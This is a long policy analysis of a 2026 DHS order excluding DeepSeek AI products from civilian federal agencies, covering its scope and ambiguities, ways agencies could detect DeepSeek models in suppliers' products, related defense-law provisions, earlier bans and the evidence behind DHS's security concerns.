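The Federal Register Act, which requires the government to publish executive orders, similarly exempts those that bind only federal agencies and their employees. The DeepSeek order is also addressed to agencies, although it affects DeepSeek and government contractors too. Contractors can look for orders under the 2018 Act in SAM.gov, the government's database for contractors, but some orders may not be listed there, according to federal purchasing rules. Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes mentions an earlier listing for DeepSeek.

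The 2025 order against Acronis became known much faster than the DeepSeek order because GSA wrote to its contractors about it within three days. DHS has also used its own power under the Act to exclude Acronis from civilian agencies, as the law firm Wiley reported in *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*.

DHS has not publicly explained why it waited in DeepSeek's case. Johnson contacted DHS and CISA for more details, but his article includes no reply from either.

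The period for requesting exceptions ended on September 22. DeepSeek's 60 days to go to court ended the same day if DHS notified the company on the date of the order. DHS may have wanted both periods to end before it drew attention to the matter. It may also have wanted agencies to remove the products before foreign hackers learned that some civilian systems still contained them. Both are guesses without direct evidence, and neither explains the further 27 days between September 22 and the filing.

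The delay was probably hardest on companies that sold software to agencies. If a supplier whose tool used a DeepSeek model had known about the order in August, it could have switched to another model or helped its customer argue for an exception. Some suppliers may have heard from their customers. The others could not read the order until October, when it was too late for an agency to apply for an exception on their behalf.

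Some members of Congress should have known about the order since July, because the Act required Mullin to notify them. Public analysis began only after the notice appeared. On October 24, Targeted News Service carried the opening of *Removing PRC Artificial Intelligence Models from Federal Agencies*, a Congressional Research Service paper by Chris Jaikaran, a specialist in cybersecurity policy. The title refers to Chinese models in general, although DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer that the order names.

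## Which products are covered

The order covers DeepSeek's own products, those of its affiliates, and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency can usually recognize products from DeepSeek or an affiliate by the maker's name. Third-party products are much harder to identify because coverage depends on how another company built them. Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes reports any definition of "implementations" in the order.

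### DeepSeek and its affiliates

DeepSeek's own products are its app, website, programming interface, and published weights and code. The 2018 Act limits orders to information technology and related services, so a Treasury engineer may still read DeepSeek's research papers.

The published accounts mention affiliates but do not list any. Federal purchasing rules normally treat two companies as affiliates if one controls the other or if the same person controls both. The hedge fund High-Flyer is an affiliate by that test because Liang Wenfeng controls both it and DeepSeek. A Beijing company that has almost the same name as DeepSeek, and has appeared beside it in the app's terms of use, is also an affiliate. High-Flyer manages investments and has little to sell to a US agency. The mention of affiliates is probably most useful because the order would still cover the app if Liang moved it to a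 new company.

The order against Acronis is worded differently. Its entry in SAM.gov, the contractor database, extends to "affiliated organizations doing business under various names in support of the parent company", as reproduced in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*. Similar wording for DeepSeek would fit High-Flyer badly, because High-Flyer is older than DeepSeek and funded it rather than working in support of it.

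The Senate bill against DeepSeek is narrower than the order. According to Congress Docket, it would give the Office of Management and Budget 60 days after enactment to write removal standards, but only for the app and its High-Flyer successors. A successor from a company that Liang owned directly would not be covered. Downloaded weights might not be either, since a file of numbers is not obviously an "application".

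Doing business with DeepSeek does not make a company its affiliate. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service within days of the model's release, but neither company controls the other. The rest of the order's wording determines whether an agency may use a DeepSeek model through Microsoft.

### Third-party products under exclusion and removal

Accounts differ on whether the order bars agencies from buying third-party products or only requires their removal. EconoTimes describes a single restriction on buying and keeping products, including third-party ones. The Korea Times also lists all the covered products together. Bot Mutiny, which follows the order's wording most closely, mentions third-party products only under the removal requirement.

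If Bot Mutiny's account is right, the difference could matter in two situations. First, Mullin's instruction about approved product lists is part of the purchase ban, so an agency might leave a third-party tool on its list even though no office could keep it. Second, some products never enter an agency's systems. For example, if a consulting firm used a DeepSeek-based tool on its own computers to write a report that the Treasury bought, the Treasury would have no tool to remove.

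The consulting firm would probably still have a problem. The law firm PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that the standard contract clause forbids contractors from supplying prohibited products or using them to perform the contract. Federal purchasing rules apply that clause to both removal and exclusion orders.

Mullin may have kept third-party products out of the purchase ban because of legal and practical limits, although DHS has not given a reason. Those same rules describe exclusion as a step against named suppliers or named products, and "third-party products and services" names neither. The Council also could not have sent its usual notice to every company that had built on DeepSeek's technology, because nobody has a list of them. A software company that loses a federal customer because of the order could complain that, unlike DeepSeek, it had no chance to object under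 the Act.

### Two readings of the phrase

A "DeepSeek implementation" could be DeepSeek's program code, one of its models, or a particular installation of a model. Programmers use "implementation" to mean a working version of a design, but people also use it for a system that someone has installed and put to use.

The order can be read narrowly, to cover a third-party product only if it runs a DeepSeek model, or broadly, to cover any product whose maker used DeepSeek technology at any stage. News outlets have paraphrased the order's wording both ways without noting the difference. The Korea Times refers to "third-party products using DeepSeek implementations", which leaves out "developed" and suggests the narrow reading. Slashdot refers to DeepSeek's models "and technology developed using them", which would include a program whose author only asked a DeepSeek model for help.

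The best evidence for the broad reading is the word "developed", because "developed using" describes how someone made a product rather than what is inside it. Mullin could have written "containing" or "running" instead. The federal purchasing rule on Kaspersky is worded more like that, covering products that include the company's software or have components that use it.

DHS's reasons for the order support the narrow reading. Bot Mutiny quotes DHS's warning that prompts may carry sensitive data to China "if used by U.S. government employees or vendors". The other main concern in the order is malware or security flaws in the models. Both risks arise when a product runs a DeepSeek model. A spreadsheet program that someone wrote with DeepSeek's help contains no model and sends no prompts to China. If a supplier challenged the removal of such a program, DHS would have trouble pointing to evidence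 of a risk.

The broad reading would also be nearly impossible to enforce. Programmers seldom record which AI model suggested which line of code, so most suppliers could not tell an agency whether DeepSeek had suggested any of theirs.

### Hard cases

The table applies both readings to products an agency might have. The last column is analysis, since there is no official guidance on any of these cases. The analysis is based mainly on whether DeepSeek's model or code is still in the finished product, because the risks cited in the order depend on that.

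| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Covered as DeepSeek's own product | Covered as DeepSeek's own product | Covered |
| DeepSeek's weights on an agency server | Covered as DeepSeek's own product | Covered as DeepSeek's own product | Covered |
| US search or cloud service that runs a DeepSeek model in US data centers | Covered | Covered | DeepSeek option covered, rest of the service not |
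| US model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Llama or Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs | Covered as DeepSeek's own product | Covered as DeepSeek's own product | Covered |
| Another company's model trained on R1's outputs | Not covered | Covered | Unclear, probably not covered |
| Software written with DeepSeek as a coding assistant | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
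| Program that includes DeepSeek's code libraries | Only the library covered, as DeepSeek's own product | Whole program covered | Library probably covered, rest of the program probably not |

**Weights on an agency server.** The order probably covers DeepSeek models that staff download free from a public website and run on the agency's own machines. An agency might argue that DeepSeek supplies it with nothing in this case, but the order warns about "the models themselves", and that warning would be pointless if only the hosted service counted.

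**American services that offer DeepSeek.** The order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek models from any company's service, including an American company's. The University of Notre Dame's rules for staff and students distinguish between the model and the services built on it. *DeepSeek Explained*, from the university's technology office, compares the model to an engine and the chatbot to a car built around it. The university does not approve services that DeepSeek controls, but it treats DeepSeek models from American providers as a separate matter.

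An agency does not have to give up a whole cloud service because one of its many models comes from DeepSeek. It could ask the provider to switch off the DeepSeek models for its account. Some AI products make this harder because they choose a model automatically for each request, often sending easy questions to a cheap one, and the customer may never see which model the product used. The agency would need the supplier of such a product to remove DeepSeek from the selection.

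**Fine-tuned models.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original repeated the Chinese government's position. Although Perplexity can fairly call R1 1776 its own model, most of what the model can do still comes from DeepSeek's training, and a hidden flaw in the original weights could survive the retraining. It would be odd if a supplier could avoid the order by changing a model slightly and renaming it.

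**Llama and Qwen models from DeepSeek.** Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by training open-weight models from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The six models are DeepSeek products because DeepSeek altered the original parameters and published the results under its own name. The order does not cover Meta's original Llama models. It does not cover Alibaba's original Qwen models either, since DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it names, as Johnson pointed out.

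**Other companies' distilled models.** DHS probably did not intend the order to cover Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models, which the American chip maker released in 2025 after using R1's outputs to help train them. The order's wording fits these models well, because Nvidia used a DeepSeek model to develop them. There is also some security argument for including them, since a model can acquire behaviors from the model that wrote its training examples. But they contain none of DeepSeek's parameters, and running them sends nothing to China. DHS has expressed concern about DeepSeek's models rather than text they produced, and it would probably have mentioned an Nvidia product if it meant to remove one from federal agencies.

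**Software written with DeepSeek's help** is ordinary code that an engineer can read and test. It may contain the model's mistakes, but any program may contain mistakes, and agencies already check software for security flaws. A supplier who pastes an agency's confidential data into DeepSeek while writing the program creates a risk that removing the program afterward would not undo.

**DeepSeek's code libraries.** A library is a set of ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. In early 2025 DeepSeek published several that help AI models run faster on Nvidia chips. One of them, DeepGEMM, speeds up the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which takes up most of a model's computing time. vLLM, a popular free program for running models, can use DeepGEMM. An agency that runs only American models could therefore have DeepSeek's code on its servers.

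Read literally, the order requires the agency to remove that code, because a library is software that DeepSeek made. Mullin may not have intended this. The accounts of the order mention data collection, the app and the models, but not libraries. Engineers can also read a library's code to see what it does, which they cannot do with a model's weights. But removing a library is usually easy, since vLLM works without DeepGEMM, so an agency has little reason to dispute whether the order covers it.

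The broad reading would also cover products from DeepSeek's rivals. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, based its Kimi K2 model on the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that turns a prompt into a reply) of DeepSeek's V3, but trained its own parameters. If borrowing an architecture counts as using an implementation, the order covers Kimi K2, even though it does not mention Moonshot. A better view is that an architecture is a design, and only working code or a trained model is an implementation.

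### Finding DeepSeek inside other products

The headline material for Udinmwen's article calls third-party implementations "a major tracking challenge". How hard they are to find depends mainly on who operates the computer they run on.

An agency can check for DeepSeek models on its own servers in several ways. A downloaded model normally comes with a configuration file that other software uses to run it, and for DeepSeek's large models this file contains the company's name. Staff can also calculate a hash of each weights file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so if the hash matches that of a file DeepSeek published, the agency has found a copy, even if someone renamed it.

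Both methods have gaps. Changing a single parameter changes the hash completely, so a fine-tuned or compressed copy will not match. Checking the configuration file can miss DeepSeek models or wrongly flag another company's model. DeepSeek's distilled Llama models have the same architecture as Meta's originals, so their files identify them as Llama. Kimi K2's file refers to DeepSeek's architecture, although the parameters are Moonshot's.

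EconoTimes notes that DeepSeek released R1's model and code under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. The license's main condition is that copies keep the original copyright notice. Searching for that notice can also reveal DeepSeek's code inside a larger program, if the supplier followed the license.

None of this works when a supplier runs the model on its own computers. Asking the product which model it uses is unreliable, because a supplier can instruct a model to give a brand name and models often get their own identity wrong. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT.

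Staff could test whether a product uses a DeepSeek model by asking about subjects censored in China, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. An answer that repeats the Chinese government's position would suggest a Chinese model, though not necessarily DeepSeek's. A frank answer would not rule out DeepSeek, because its models can be retrained to remove the censorship, as Perplexity did with R1 1776.

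A more technical test counts tokens, the fragments of text into which a model splits a prompt. Model families split the same sentence differently, and programming interfaces usually report the token count for billing. If the counts for many test sentences match DeepSeek's, the product probably runs a DeepSeek model. But many finished products do not show token counts, and a supplier can switch models after the test.

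### Inventories of software and AI components

Agencies can also ask suppliers for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. An SBOM normally gives each component's name, version and supplier, and shows which components depend on which others. An SBOM for a program that includes DeepGEMM should therefore list DeepGEMM and name DeepSeek as its supplier.

An ordinary SBOM is less useful for models. It describes the software that a supplier delivers, so it may omit a model that the supplier reaches over the internet. A model that comes with the product may be listed only as a large data file, or not listed at all.

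Two common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have AI fields where a supplier can record which models a product contains, which earlier model each one came from and what data it was trained on. For the document tool that might send the Treasury lawyer's memo to DeepSeek, such an inventory could list both the model and the company hosting it. It could also show that an American model began as a fine-tuned copy of R1.

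These inventories depend on what the supplier knows and chooses to record. A small software company may buy access to a model from a second company that rents it from a third, and may know only the brand name it pays for. Developers also share datasets, so a company could train on text from R1 without realizing it. An inventory of components has no obvious place for a coding assistant, because the assistant is not part of the product, which makes the broad reading even harder to apply. An SBOM also describes a product at one point in time, so it can become outdated overnight if an online service changes its model.

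Agencies do not always get even this much. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew a government-wide policy on software security and left each agency to decide what evidence to ask its suppliers for. Agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but it is organized by purpose, such as sorting claims or translating documents. An entry may list the supplier's brand but not the underlying model.

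Contracts offer a more direct route. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported on October 1 that GSA had issued a policy on buying AI that contracting officers could use immediately, before a formal rule. Any terms in it about naming models would help only with future purchases. For software it already has, an agency would need to ask each supplier in writing whether the product uses a DeepSeek model or a derivative of one, directly or through another company. It could also ask for notice before any change of model.

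### Guidance since October

News coverage since October shows no public guidance from DHS, CISA or the Office of Management and Budget on what "implementations" means or how agencies should search for them. Agencies may have received instructions privately, as they received the order.

The Acronis order left a similar gap. The National Law Review wrote that contractors had to "speculate" about which uses of Acronis products were prohibited, because the officials who write federal purchasing rules had not addressed the question. Contractors could at least start by searching for the Acronis name, since the company sells products under it.

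DHS could settle most of the hard cases with a page of questions and answers. But officials cannot broaden an order, so if DHS adopted the narrow reading now and later wanted to remove models trained on R1's outputs, it would probably need a new order.

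## Military and intelligence systems, and earlier DeepSeek bans

Within civilian agencies, the order exempts national security systems and, in the wording that Bot Mutiny quotes, "secure compartmented information systems". (The usual legal term is "sensitive compartmented information", so "secure" is probably a slip.) Other rules bar DeepSeek from most of the exempt systems, and Congress passed the main ones seven months before Mullin acted.

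### Where the order stops

Section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code defines a national security system, and federal purchasing rules use the same definition for orders under the 2018 Act. The definition covers any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or another organization runs for it, if the system's function, operation or use:

- involves intelligence work;
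- involves making or breaking codes for national security purposes;
- helps commanders direct military forces;
- involves equipment built into a weapon; or
- is essential for directly carrying out a military or intelligence mission.

A system also qualifies as a national security system, whatever its purpose, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. The statute excludes routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, only from the last item on the list. A payroll system that is classified because it holds the names of undercover officers therefore still qualifies.

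Sensitive compartmented information is classified information about or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analysis. Intelligence agencies divide it into compartments, such as one for intercepted communications, and approve people for each compartment separately so that a single spy or leak exposes less. Because all of it is classified, any system built to handle it is also a national security system. The order probably mentions these systems separately because the 2018 Act puts a different official in charge of them.

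The State Department has an ordinary office network, OpenNet, and a separate network, ClassNet, for documents classified up to Secret. The order covers OpenNet, so it applies when a diplomat drafts talking points there for a trade meeting. The talking points may be sensitive, but sensitive unclassified documents do not make an office network a national security system. The order does not apply when the same diplomat reads a Secret cable on ClassNet.

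The DHS order applies only to civilian agencies' systems that are not national security systems. The Pentagon's payroll system is not a national security system, because the statute excludes routine applications such as payroll. The order still does not cover it, because it belongs to the Defense Department.

The order's coverage of some systems is less clear. If an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau reads Chinese newspapers on an unclassified computer, the computer may count as part of a national security system because the work is an intelligence activity. The Coast Guard is an armed service, but it belongs to DHS in peacetime. Its personnel records appear to fall under the order, while the systems it uses to command ships do not. Each agency uses a NIST guideline to decide which of its systems are national security systems, so two departments could treat similar systems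 differently.

### The December 2025 law

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, included two provisions on DeepSeek. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year to set military policy, and members often attach related measures to it.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to "require the exclusion and removal of covered artificial intelligence" from the Pentagon's systems and devices. The section does not distinguish between classified and unclassified systems, so it applies to both. It also bars contractors from using DeepSeek in their work for the Pentagon.

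"Covered artificial intelligence" means any AI that DeepSeek developed, including successors. It also includes AI from High-Flyer, any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, and any entity in which High-Flyer directly or indirectly holds at least 20 percent. This definition settles some questions that the DHS order leaves open. DeepSeek's downloaded weights are plainly AI that DeepSeek developed, wherever they run. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models are not, even though Nvidia used R1's outputs to help train them. A code library such as DeepGEMM is probably not covered either, because software that multiplies tables of numbers is not AI by itself.

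The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientifically valid research; evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security; counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities; and mission-critical functions. The Secretary must then take the steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk. Waiver requests have no deadline, so a military laboratory that discovers a DeepSeek model in one of its tools in November can still ask for a waiver, whereas a civilian agency that discovers one then has missed the DHS order's 60-day window.

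Section 1532 is less strict about other Chinese developers. The Secretary had to "consider" issuing guidance against AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on certain US government lists, if he found that the AI posed a national security risk, but he did not have to issue it. The Congressional Research Service report *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described the section as prohibiting the Pentagon from using systems from those countries as well as DeepSeek's. This overstates the prohibition, because only the ban on DeepSeek and High-Flyer is automatic.

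Section 6604 is narrower and covers the intelligence agencies. It gave the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) 60 days, until February 16, 2026, to write standards and guidelines requiring the removal of DeepSeek from national security systems. These include systems that contractors or others run for an intelligence agency. The standards must contain exceptions for national security purposes and research, and rules for limiting the risk when someone uses an exception. An analyst who studies Chinese AI could therefore still have lawful access to DeepSeek.

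The agencies must remove "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. That clearly includes the app but, like the Senate bill's similar wording, may not include downloaded weights. The section sets a minimum, so the DNI could have written broader standards. Neither section requires officials to publish their instructions, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they met the deadlines.

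TechCrunch's report on the DHS order, as Bot Mutiny relays it, mentions the December law only in connection with intelligence systems. That account omits the Pentagon's rule, which is the stricter of the two, so a reader could wrongly conclude that most of the military had no such rule.

### Systems outside all three rules

The DHS order and the two sections of the December law differ in what they cover. The table shows which of them applies to each kind of system, and whether it covers a DeepSeek model that staff have downloaded.

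| System | Rule on DeepSeek | Downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency's ordinary system | DHS order | Probably covered |
| Any Defense Department system | Section 1532 | Covered |
| Intelligence agency's national security system outside the Defense Department | Section 6604 | Unclear |
| Intelligence agency's ordinary system outside the Defense Department | Neither section; the DHS order does not cover intelligence agencies | Not covered |
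| Civilian department's classified system, not run by or for an intelligence agency | None of the three | Not covered |

ClassNet appears to belong in the last row. The DHS order exempts it as a national security system. Section 1532 does not apply because ClassNet is not a Pentagon network, and section 6604 does not apply because the State Department as a whole is not an intelligence agency, although its intelligence bureau is. The Treasury lawyer could face the same gap if the sanctions memo quoted a Secret report, because the lawyer would then have to write it on a classified network, where none of the three rules addresses DeepSeek.

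In practice the lawyer still could not use the app there. Agencies keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so a computer on one cannot reach DeepSeek's servers. To run the model there, someone would have to copy its weights onto an approved drive and persuade the official responsible for the network's security to allow them, and that official would have good reason to refuse. Under a 2022 presidential memorandum, the National Security Agency can also issue binding instructions for national security systems across the government.

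An order from the Secretary of Defense under the 2018 Act would close the gap for classified systems like ClassNet, but there is no public sign that he or the DNI has issued one against DeepSeek. The DNI's office posted its Acronis order on SAM.gov, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), but a secret order against DeepSeek could exist without appearing there. Both officials may also have seen little need for an order. Unless the Council made its recommendation unusually early, they would have received it after the December law had dealt with most of their systems.

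### Bans in 2025

Government bodies started banning DeepSeek within days of R1's release on January 20, 2025. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, listed the first of them that February. The table also includes the Commerce Department, which acted in March.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they banned |
|---|---|---|
| January 24 | US Navy | Any use of DeepSeek's models by its personnel, including personal use |
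| January 28 | Defense Information Systems Agency | Access to DeepSeek from Pentagon networks |
| About January 30 | Chief Administrative Officer of the House of Representatives | DeepSeek on House devices and for official work |
| January 31 | NASA | DeepSeek with NASA data, or on its devices and networks |
| January 31 | Texas | DeepSeek and other AI apps with ties to China, on state devices |
| February 10 | New York | DeepSeek's app on state devices and networks |
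| February 11 | Virginia | DeepSeek on state devices and networks |
| March | Commerce Department bureaus | DeepSeek on government devices |

The Navy's memo was the broadest, barring service members from using DeepSeek "in any capacity" because of the model's origin and "potential security and ethical concerns". It therefore covered sailors' use at home, while the DHS order does not cover home use by civilian employees. Mullin's order is dated exactly eighteen months after the memo.

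The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computer network, blocked access to DeepSeek after reports that Defense Department employees had used it on government devices for about two days. Bloomberg reported at the time that Pentagon staff could still use a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an approved AI platform that did not connect directly to DeepSeek's servers in China. Section 1532 ended that access, at least without a waiver, because it bans the AI itself regardless of how staff reach it.

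Microsoft drew the same distinction when it barred its employees from using the DeepSeek app but continued to offer R1 to its cloud customers. TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned* lists the company alongside the Commerce Department and the Navy among those that had banned DeepSeek.

Texas was the first state to act. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, set the tightest deadline. He signed an executive order on February 11, and Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* records that state employees had to delete the app by the next day. His order also forbids anyone, including visitors with personal phones, to use DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks. Tennessee and several other states later adopted bans. The state bans do not apply to federal agencies, nor does the House's rule, which covers only the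 House.

The Energy Department also barred general use of DeepSeek. In FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek*, however, Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer at the department, said that two of its national laboratories had studied the model. As a result, the department was considering approving some elements of it, an option that the order later ruled out for civilian agencies.

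### How much the order changed

Nobody has published a count of the federal employees or systems that used DeepSeek before July 2026, or of what agencies removed after the order. An Associated Press report in Newsday about a June 2025 bill described the extent of federal use as "unknown".

The available evidence suggests light use. The Pentagon employees had access to the app for about two days before the block, and the Energy Department's laboratories and NIST ran DeepSeek's models to study them. In none of these cases did a civilian agency rely on DeepSeek for daily work. If a large department had built an important service on it, removal would probably have caused enough disruption for reporters or members of Congress to notice by December.

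This evidence is weakest for suppliers' products, because the early bans and network blocks would not have revealed a DeepSeek model inside a product. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already common in American business, so some federal suppliers had probably adopted them too. Federal use could therefore have been larger than the known cases suggest, without most of the users knowing.

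The order changed almost nothing for NASA and Commerce Department employees who wanted to use DeepSeek's app at work, because both agencies had banned it more than a year earlier. It mattered more at agencies with no ban of their own, which now have a rule without having had to assess the company themselves. Only a handful of the roughly one hundred agencies in the civilian executive branch had announced a policy on DeepSeek, and many of the hundred are small boards and commissions with few technical staff.

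The order mattered more for agencies that might have wanted to approve DeepSeek. Before July, the Energy Department could have read its laboratories' findings and approved a DeepSeek model for scientists to run on a closed server. It now needs an exception from CISA to do that on an ordinary system.

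## The security case and the objections to it

DHS gave its reasons in a part of the order headed "Summary of Risks from Source". It alleged in the notice that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", according to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*. A threat vector is a route by which an attacker could do harm. DHS's argument comes down to five claims:

1. DeepSeek's servers, and so its users' data, are in China.
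2. Chinese law gives the government wide access to private companies' computers.
3. Prompts and account details from officials or contractors could give China useful intelligence.
4. DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical security flaws.
5. The models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses.

DHS reported no confirmed breach in the order. The 2018 Act is about risk, so DHS did not need to show one, but its argument then depends on the evidence for each claim. Bot Mutiny names three of the sources in the order's footnotes: DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure. The committee report is presumably *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which the Select Committee on the CCP published in April 2025. NowSecure's analysis dates from February 2025, so both were more than a year old when Mullin issued the order.

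### Data storage in China

DeepSeek's own privacy policy supports the first claim. When R1 came out, the company told users that it kept their information on servers in the People's Republic of China. It revised the policy in February 2025 and again said that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China.

DeepSeek's privacy policy covers account details such as an email address or phone number, everything a user types or uploads, and technical details such as the device model and network address. At first it also listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms". People type with slightly different timing, so this data can help a company recognize someone. DeepSeek dropped the phrase in the February revision, but the remaining device details still allow some fingerprinting.

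South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. DeepSeek told the regulator that it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's design, and that it had stopped sending prompts there on April 10.

*DeepSeek Unmasked* makes a more serious allegation, that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The evidence came from Feroot Security, a Canadian firm that found code on DeepSeek's web login page capable of contacting China Mobile's systems. Feroot and the outside researchers who checked its work saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule out such transfers for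 other users.

DeepSeek has also failed to protect data from outsiders. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it, but it is unclear whether anyone else had found it first. An official's prompts could therefore have reached criminals or another country's spies without any action by the Chinese government.

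### Chinese law and its reach

According to the order, China's legal system "permits extensive authority" for government cyber and intelligence bodies to access companies' infrastructure. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Woollacott quotes any reference to a particular statute. Three are relevant:

- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law" (Article 7). It also lets intelligence agencies ask them for that help (Article 14).
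- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that run networks to give technical support to the police and state security agencies in national security and criminal cases.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for such cases. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures.

Scholars disagree about the first of these laws. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security policy, argued in 2017 that it went beyond protecting China from foreign spies and obliged citizens and companies to help with China's own intelligence gathering. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School replied in 2024 that Western accounts overstate what Article 7 means. He pointed out that the article is a general statement, limited by the words "in accordance with law", and that the same law requires intelligence agencies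 to respect people's rights.

But Daum also thought the wording made little practical difference, because the Chinese government has other ways to get what it wants. Donald Clarke of George Washington University had reached a similar view in 2019, when he reviewed a legal opinion that Huawei had submitted to American regulators. The opinion stressed the limits on what the state could legally ask of Huawei. Clarke answered that a company could not rely on those limits, because Chinese courts would not enforce them against the security services.

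The dispute is therefore mostly about what Article 7 means. Neither Daum nor Clarke suggests that a company in Hangzhou could safely refuse a serious request from state security. DHS's phrase "extensive authority" fairly describes the Data Security Law, even on a cautious reading of Article 7.

Legal access does not show that the authorities have used it. China's foreign ministry denied in February 2025 that the government had ever made companies collect or store data illegally, but the denial did not cover demands that are legal in China. That June, according to Nellis, Reuters reported that a senior US official had concluded that DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence operations. If the official was right, the debate over statutes matters less, because DeepSeek would already be helping. But the official was anonymous, and neither Bot Mutiny nor Woollacott lists the allegation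 among DHS's reasons.

### The intelligence value of prompts

Third, DHS claims that the data "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". In Woollacott's longer quotation, this could happen when someone combines the data with publicly available information.

If Chinese officials read a Treasury lawyer's draft sanctions memo before the Treasury announced the sanctions, they could warn the company named in it, which could then move its money. Even a vague prompt could be useful to them if the account showed who wrote it.

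China may be able to identify a DeepSeek user from data it already has. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, lists earlier thefts, including federal personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management and Equifax's data on about half of all Americans. An intelligence service with those files could match a phone number from a DeepSeek account to a Treasury employee and look up that person's debts and relatives. Lohn also warned that people now tell AI systems things they would once have told only a therapist or a spouse, and that a thief could use those records to coerce them.

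This claim is plausible, but DHS gave no example. Civilian agencies' known use of DeepSeek was light, and agencies generally forbid staff to put sensitive material into unapproved services. The order also does not cover personal phones, so a lawyer who breaks the rules by typing the memo into DeepSeek on one would still send the same data to the same servers.

### Flaws in the iPhone app

NowSecure, an American company that tests mobile apps, installed DeepSeek's app on real iPhones, watched what it sent over the network and examined its code and stored files. It reported several flaws:

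- The app switched off an iPhone safeguard that blocks unencrypted connections, and it sent some registration and device data unencrypted.
- For some other data, it used an outdated encryption method called Triple DES, with a key written into the app. Every copy had the same key, so anyone who extracted it could decrypt the data.
- It stored usernames, passwords and encryption keys insecurely on the phone.
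- It collected many details about the device, which could help to identify the user, and sent data to Volcano Engine's servers.

NowSecure advised companies and governments to remove the DeepSeek app, and Virginia's governor issued the state's ban five days later. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed executive order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* records that the order cited studies that found unencrypted data transmission and other flaws.

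These are serious mistakes for an app with millions of users. Someone on the same public Wi-Fi network could have read the unencrypted data or tampered with it. However, the examples NowSecure published were details such as the phone's operating system version and language setting, rather than prompts. The flaws look more like careless programming than spying, since DeepSeek receives the prompts anyway and does not need to weaken its own encryption to read them.

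A company can also fix flaws like these with an update, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek has done so. Mullin issued the order more than seventeen months after NowSecure's report, long enough for DeepSeek to release many new versions of the app. If DHS did not test a recent version, its statement that the app "contains multiple critical vulnerabilities" may be out of date.

### The objection about downloaded models

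The main objection to the order is that most of this evidence does not apply to open-weight models that agencies run on American computers. When the Treasury lawyer uses a model on the department's own server, the memo never reaches DeepSeek, so neither Chinese law nor the app's flaws can expose it.

The table shows which of DHS's concerns apply to three ways of using DeepSeek. The middle column is based on the assumption that the American company keeps prompts in the United States and does not pass them on.

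| DHS's concern | DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek model at an American cloud company | DeepSeek model on an agency's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored in China | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Chinese government access to that data | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Intelligence from prompts and accounts | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Flaws in the iPhone app | Applies to the app | Does not apply | Does not apply |
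| Malware or other weaknesses in the models | Applies | Applies | Applies |

According to Lohn, major American companies use Chinese models because they can download them and run them on their own servers, which is more private than sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet.

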